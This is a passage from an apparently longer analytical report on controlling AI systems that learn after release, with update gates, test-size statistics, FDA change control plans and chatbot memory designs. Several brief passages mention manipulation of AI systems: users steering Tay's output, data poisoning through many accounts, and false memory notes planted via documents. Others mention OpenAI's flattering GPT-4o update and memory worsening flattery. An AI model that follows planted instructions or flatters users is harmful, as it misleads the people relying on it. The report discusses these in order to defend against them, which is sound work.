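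Read literally, their definition excludes frozen models. They say Tesla's Autopilot was not learning software, yet they use a fatal crash involving it to argue for outside review, because the driver of the other vehicle had not chosen to take part. This suggests their concern is wider than their definition. Their argument depends on two facts: learning software changes after release, and nobody can reliably trace its errors to their cause. A frozen model does not change, but its errors are just as hard to trace, so the demands for review, openness and extra testing also apply to it. The demand for a controlled learning environment applies only to its training data.

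Systems like Grok fit the definition badly for another reason. Users' posts changed the bot's behaviour even though its parameters stayed the same. A more useful criterion is whether the system's answers depend on material the developer could not have seen when testing it. That would cover a chatbot with a memory and an agent that reads the web, whether or not their parameters change.

A harder objection concerns the word "foreseeable". Miller and colleagues concede that Microsoft may not have anticipated this particular risk, but say it should have anticipated that Tay might do something unexpected. If that makes a failure foreseeable, then every failure of a learning system is foreseeable, and the word no longer distinguishes a developer who ignored an obvious danger from one who missed an obscure one.

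The objection is right about blame for particular failures. The EU's definition of foreseeable misuse avoids the problem because it covers what people or other systems will predictably do, not whether the AI system might surprise its maker. But a developer who expects surprises still has a duty to prepare for them. A developer who cannot predict what a system will become can start with a small audience, watch closely and keep the ability to stop the system. A developer who can predict a particular kind of misuse, such as strangers dictating a bot's words, should also guard against it. Microsoft would have failed on both counts, since it opened Tay to everyone at once and let strangers use the repeat function.

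The extra care should also depend on how much harm the system could do. In 2011, the same three writers said they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". That makes sense for a system that speaks in public or controls a car, but it would be a poor rule for spam filters, which have long learned from users' corrections and would soon stop working well if they could not adapt to new kinds of spam.

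### The assumption behind each measure

*Hazard analysis* assumes that the system stays as the analyst described it. FMEA works best when a system has separate parts with separate jobs, but a language model does many jobs with the same parameters. In the city's STPA diagram, the web team controls what the chatbot tells residents. If the chatbot learns from its conversations, residents share some of that control, and the diagram needs another arrow to show this. A situation that the team has tested and counted as known and harmless can also become hazardous again without anyone noticing.

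*Input limits* rest on the idea that a harmful answer comes from a harmful request. A filter that checks one message at a time can approve a thousand messages that each look acceptable but together teach the chatbot to be rude. It can also approve a message that the software stores and adds to the model's input weeks later, when the filter may not check it again. Limits that ordinary software enforces on the model's actions weaken much less, because nothing the model learns can remove them.

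*Staged release* relies on the system in the last stage being the same one that people tried in the first. This is true of a frozen model, but a learning system changes as new people use it. The city's three trial stages would produce 23,000 questions, and residents would send more than that in the first five days after the general release. From then on, most of what the chatbot had learned from its users would have come after the last decision to go ahead.

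*Fallbacks* work only if something sound remains when the main component fails. If the city's smaller reserve model reads the same memory as the main one, a false entry can mislead both, which is a common-cause failure. A rollback has a similar weakness, because it restores the earlier parameters but does not remove a false memory or change the posts that a bot reads. Going back to an earlier Grok model would not have helped if the old instructions had stayed in place.

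*Monitoring* depends on the team knowing what normal behaviour looks like. Suppose a learning chatbot's error rate starts at 2% and grows by a tenth every month. After a year it will be about 6.3%, but an alarm that goes off only when the rate doubles from one month to the next won't have gone off. Comparing every month with the original 2% would reveal the rise but not its cause, because the users may have changed as well. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran into this problem when they had an email agent work through 20 months of real messages from Enron, an energy company, in the period before it collapsed. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the messages were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers had to put the same questions to saved copies of the system, which a team cannot do if it only counts incidents.

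## Controls for systems that keep learning

A developer whose system keeps learning can control what it learns from, how fast it changes and whom each change affects. The table lists five options, from the least learning to the most.

| Option | What it prevents | What still gets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning after release | Users changing how the system treats other people | Faults present at release, and errors that appear as the world changes | The system never improves |
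| Periodic updates, each tested like a new release | Changes that nobody has tested | Faults too rare or too well hidden for the tests | Delay, and the price of testing every version |
| Learning only from verified data | Most false or abusive examples | The checkers' own mistakes, and subjects they never check | Staff time, and slow learning from few examples |
| A separate memory for each user | One user's words reaching another user | False notes about the user, and habits that harm that user | The system cannot use one person's correction to help the next |
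| Continuous updates within set bounds | Changes beyond the bounds | Bad behaviour inside the bounds | Constant monitoring, and bounds that are hard to draw |

Developers can combine these controls. The city might freeze its chatbot's parameters, give each resident who logs in a separate memory, and release a retrained model twice a year.

### Locking a system

Medical device regulators call an algorithm "locked" if it does not change during use. Locking ensures that users get the version that passed the tests. China's regulator does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that makers elsewhere generally lock their devices too.

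Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails*, ask whether companies should let their products evolve on their own or lock them and update them periodically. They warn that a locked algorithm can also get worse because the world changes. For example, a trading program that learned from calm markets may do badly in a crisis.

Google's flu model is a well-known example of a system that became less accurate over time. In 2008, Google researchers noticed that searches about flu tracked the spread of the illness, and they built a model to predict outbreaks. It was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was. CSET's *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI* suggests that people's search habits had changed, partly because Google had changed its own product, though the company released few details. Google tried several times to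 repair the model and gave up in 2015, which shows that updating a model does not always restore its accuracy.

The city can avoid some of this decline by having the chatbot take its facts from approved pages, which staff can edit without changing the model's parameters. This does not help when residents start asking about something new or describe their circumstances in words the model handles badly.

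Slow decline is also easy to miss. *AEGIS* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) database of adverse events cannot capture it, because gradual degradation is not a reportable event. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) argued that regulators should concentrate on monitoring risks continuously, whether or not an algorithm is locked. That seems right, since someone needs to notice when a locked system has gone out of date.

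### How often to update

How often a developer should update depends on how fast the old version gets worse and how risky each update is. Suppose the error rate of a locked chatbot rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, and an update brings it back down. Each update also has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that adds 8 percentage points to the error rate for a month. On average, then, faults from one update add 0.4 percentage points to the error rate for a month.

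With an update every *T* months, decline adds 0.1*T* points on average and the updates add 0.4/*T*.

| Time between updates | Added by decline | Added by faulty updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 months | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

The best interval between updates is two months. If better testing caught three-quarters of the faulty updates, the expected harm per update would fall to 0.1 and the best interval to one month. A developer with good tests can therefore update more often, and has less reason to let the system learn without testing.

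### An update gate

The city could use an update gate, a fixed procedure that every new version of the system must pass before it replaces the current one.

1. The team collects the month's questions from residents who have agreed to this, and benefits staff write or approve the right answer to each one it will use.
2. It removes personal data, abuse and duplicates, then limits how much any one resident can contribute. In the earlier example, 5% of residents sent 51% of the messages. If the team used no more than two messages from each person, those residents would supply 10 of every 105, or less than 10%.
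3. It trains a candidate on the new examples mixed with the old ones, so that the model does not lose what it had already learned.
4. It runs the candidate unseen beside the current version. Both answer the same questions, but residents see only the current version's answers.
5. Staff compare the two sets of answers without knowing which version wrote which. They look at the overall error rate, at groups such as self-employed residents, and at every question from past incidents.
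6. The team either rejects the candidate or releases it in stages, keeping the current version ready for a rollback.

Miller and colleagues asked for a controlled environment in which software could learn. The first two steps provide one, but they have gaps. An attacker with 500 accounts can get around a limit on each account, and data poisoning may need only a few hundred examples. Having staff approve the answers is a stronger protection, because a false answer still needs approval no matter how many people send it.

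Requiring staff to approve answers before the chatbot learns from them limits how much it can learn. If staff can check 200 of 5,000 answers a day, the chatbot can learn from only 4% of them. If staff check only the answers that residents complain about, it will learn nothing from a resident who was wrongly told that she did not qualify and left without complaining. A random sample would include some cases like hers.

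Running a candidate version unseen is safe for residents, but it does not show how they would respond to it. If the candidate asks a resident to clarify her question, nobody answers. Testing this way is even harder with an agent that can act, because two versions must not both close the same claim. The candidate would have to propose actions without carrying them out, so the team would see only its first step in a long task.

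The comparison also has to measure the right thing, unlike OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update.

### How many cases the comparison needs

Suppose the current version fails at a rate *p*₁, and the team wants to catch any candidate whose rate has risen to *p*₂. With *q* = 1 − *p*, the number of cases it needs for each version is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)²(*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

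The figure 1.645 caps at 5% the chance of rejecting a candidate that is no worse. The figure 0.842 gives the team an 80% chance (80% power) of catching a candidate that has reached *p*₂.

For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the first bracket squared is 6.185, the second bracket is 0.002995, and the squared difference is 0.000001. The formula then gives about 18,500 cases per version. The current version would fail about 18 of them and the candidate about 37.

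| Rise the team wants to catch | Cases per version | Time needed, at 200 checked answers per version per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | about 900 | 5 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 18,500 | 3 months |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | about 185,500 | 2½ years |

The city can therefore use a monthly gate to check the system's ordinary error rate, but not the rate of rare disasters. For those, it has to rely on test attacks on the system and on limits that ordinary software enforces.

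The formula assumes that each version gets different questions. If both versions answer the same questions, the team can ignore those that both pass or both fail. The required number of questions is then about 6.185 times the share that exactly one version fails, divided by (*p*₂ − *p*₁)². If the candidate repeats all the old failures and adds as many new ones, that share is 0.1% and about 6,200 questions are enough. If the two versions fail on unrelated questions, the share is about 0.3% and using the same questions saves nothing.

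Even with enough cases, the test will pass one in five candidates that double the failure rate. If the rule is to release a candidate unless the test finds a difference, smaller tests will let more of them through. With 2,000 cases per version, the same formula gives only about a 20% chance of detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, so a developer who ran fewer cases would be more likely to get a worse candidate released.

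China's rules for medical devices have a similar weakness. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, if retraining on new data makes a statistically significant difference to performance, it counts as a major change and needs a new submission. The maker can manage other retraining itself. Unless the regulator also sets a minimum test size, a small test will make most changes look minor.

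A better rule is to use a non-inferiority test, in which the developer decides beforehand how much worse a new version may be than the current one and releases it only if the results rule out a larger decline. If the test is too small to rule that out, the new version is rejected. When both versions have a true failure rate of 0.1%, testing about 12,400 cases per version gives an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 0.1 percentage points in that rate.

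### Small changes that add up

When updates are frequent, a margin can let small losses add up, because each version can be slightly worse than the last. Researchers on drug trials call this bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated successive updates to diagnostic software. They judged each version on sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Every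 update was acceptable under this rule, but both measures fell by 1.25 points every two updates.

Suppose the software starts at 90% on both.

| Updates approved | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 20 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Diagnostic software can miss more than twice as many ill people after 20 updates, even if each update is acceptable compared with the one before it. Feng and colleagues consistently found this kind of decline when they tested each update only against the latest approved version. The maker may be acting in good faith, since it might be simplifying the software or making it cheaper.

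The remedy is to keep a fixed reference version and compare every candidate with it as well as with the previous version. In this example, the second update would fail because it is worse than the original on both measures. A fixed reference would also help the city's gate. If the failure rate started at 0.1% and every update raised it by a tenth, a comparison with the previous version on 18,500 cases would at first catch fewer than one update in ten. After seven updates the rate would have almost doubled, and a comparison with the original would have about a 77% chance of detecting the increase.

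Testing against a fixed reference is not enough. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. Testing only against the original worked almost as badly as approving everything, because a version that had lost most of the earlier gains could still beat the original. Feng and colleagues got much steadier results by requiring each candidate to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions, and by limiting the total chance of error across a series of tests. This approach slows improvement somewhat. In the same simulation, simply comparing each candidate with the latest version gave the best average performance, because the tests were less strict.

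*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the earlier methods are guaranteed to control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. If the benefit rules change, the city's original chatbot will start giving wrong answers, and updates will easily outperform it. The city therefore also needs an absolute limit, such as an error rate below 2% on questions that staff have updated to match the current rules.

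### Plans for change in medical devices

American regulators have turned some of these ideas into a formal procedure. A maker ordinarily needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect how safe or effective a device is. The most common kind of review took a median of about 170 days for AI devices authorised between April and June 2026, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get particular changes approved in advance. The plan is optional, and the FDA reviews it together with the device.

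Officials explained its three parts in a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether the change will be automatic or manual, and whether it will apply to every copy of the device or only to some.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
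3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the device as it was before any modification, which is a safeguard against bio-creep.

If a change is in the plan and passes the plan's tests, the maker can release it without a new submission. Such changes may include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting the same type of input from a new source, or adapting the device to a group of patients within the population it already covers. The device's intended use has to stay the same. The FDA also recommends that the labelling mention the plan and describe each change the maker has made.

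The webinar gives the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in images taken with the help of a drug. Its plan lets the maker speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The maker retrains the model to be 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so it can release the new version. The maker then wants to change the dose of the drug, which needs a new submission because the plan does not mention doses.

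A predetermined change control plan can cover a device that learns continuously. For automatic changes, the officials suggested limiting the range of updates, and they urged makers to discuss such plans with the FDA before applying. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). At the webinar, officials had no specific advice for generative AI, but the FDA (2026) has since asked for public comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use it.

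### What the FDA has authorised

Few medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for three years, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a count for one year. Innolitics, a consultancy, has more recent figures.

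| Count | Period | AI devices authorised | With a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 (5.4%) |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 2024 | 168 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Innolitics | April–June 2026 | 86 | 12 (14.0%) |

The counts conflict. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025 alone. Added to the 28 for 2024, that makes 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Poor records may explain part of the discrepancy, since the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed about 9 of the 34 radiology devices in that review. Plans have probably become more common, but by any of these counts most new AI devices do not have one.

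The public also learns little about how the plans work. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 72% of the public records in Dabek's study covered all four elements the researchers looked for. The radiology review found that none of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or stated how much decline would trigger retraining. A maker may have given the FDA these details privately, but a hospital cannot tell from the summary when a device is due for an update.

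Fibresolve is one of the few devices with a published account of an update made under a plan. It reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the second version with the one the FDA had authorised, using the same 300 patients. The new version also uses age, sex and lung capacity. When lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 patients, the old version takes over.

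With the new version, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, or from 34 to 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the plan only required the new version to be no more than 10 points worse, and the results clearly ruled out a larger drop. The new version also had to meet the original device's minimum standards.

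This is a sound use of a fixed reference, though the margin was generous, since a version that missed eight more of the 83 patients would still have been within it. The scans came from patients recorded between 2005 and 2018, so the test could not show whether the software still suits today's patients. If every future version is tested on the same 300 people, the maker will tend to keep versions that happen to do well on them. Employees of Fibresolve's maker helped write the study.

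The European Union has a similar mechanism. Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system does not need a new assessment if the provider defined it in advance, but the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A proposed reform would add change control plans to the EU's rules on medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that these plans would cover only changes a maker can foresee when it applies, and that foreseeing changes is often impossible with innovative AI. This is a real limit, but a plan that allowed unforeseen changes would leave the regulator with nothing specific to check.

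### Memory in current products

Public chatbots mostly change between conversations through memory. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, in addition to the notes it already saved. Users could turn off either kind of memory, delete individual notes, or open a temporary chat that neither used memory nor added to it. Deleting a conversation did not delete notes saved from it, so users had to delete both to remove a fact completely.

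A separate memory for each user keeps one person's details from reaching another, but it can still bring up details where the user does not want them. Willison described a harmless case in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025). He asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and it added a sign with the name of the town, Half Moon Bay, taken from earlier conversations. The same thing could be serious if a resident's notes about a violent husband turned up in a letter she was drafting to her landlord.

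When Anthropic introduced memory for Claude in the autumn of 2025, it gave each project its own memory, so notes about one client stay out of work for another. Users can read and edit a summary of what Claude remembers, and Claude keeps no memories from incognito chats. Anthropic said it had tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns or help people get round its safeguards, and had made adjustments, but it gave no figures.

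Memory can also make a system worse for the person it is meant to suit. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Keeping each user's memory separate does not prevent this, because the harm occurs within a single account. A developer could test for it by putting the same questions to a new account and, with users' permission, to copies of accounts with long histories.

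Most of these controls depend on users checking the notes the assistant has saved. That works for a wrong address, but not for false notes like those Pulipaka and colleagues planted through documents, because the user does not know they are there. A stronger design would record where each note came from and let the assistant store something from a document only after the user confirmed it. Ordinary software could also stop any remembered instruction from authorising a payment. Old notes could expire, as the results of Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest, but the assistant would then lose some notes that users wanted to keep.

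### Continuous updates within bounds

Some products update their parameters almost continuously. The coding tool Cursor has a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Its developers explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that they released new versions to users several times a day and used data on which suggestions people accepted to train the next one. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

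They gave an example of how the training can teach the model to stay silent. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and no suggestion scores zero. If a programmer will accept with probability *p*, the expected score for making the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. This is Chow's rule for abstention, except that the model learns the threshold from its users. The released version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often.

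The product sets the bounds here, because Tab can only propose edits and a programmer sees each one before accepting it. Bounds on the model's parameters would be much less useful, because no single parameter in a large model has a plain meaning, and limiting how far each can move does not determine what the model may write. Bounds work well on a few settings that people understand. For example, the city could let software adjust its chatbot's abstention threshold according to the daily staff checks, but never below 85%. Someone who corrupted the checks could then make the chatbot only somewhat overconfident.

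Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. A programmer in a hurry may accept code with a security flaw, and the model will learn to suggest more code like it. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours, so its developers could detect a tiny change in how often people accepted its suggestions. To find out whether flawed code had become more common, they would need a person or a reliable program to examine thousands of suggestions from each version before the next one replaced it.
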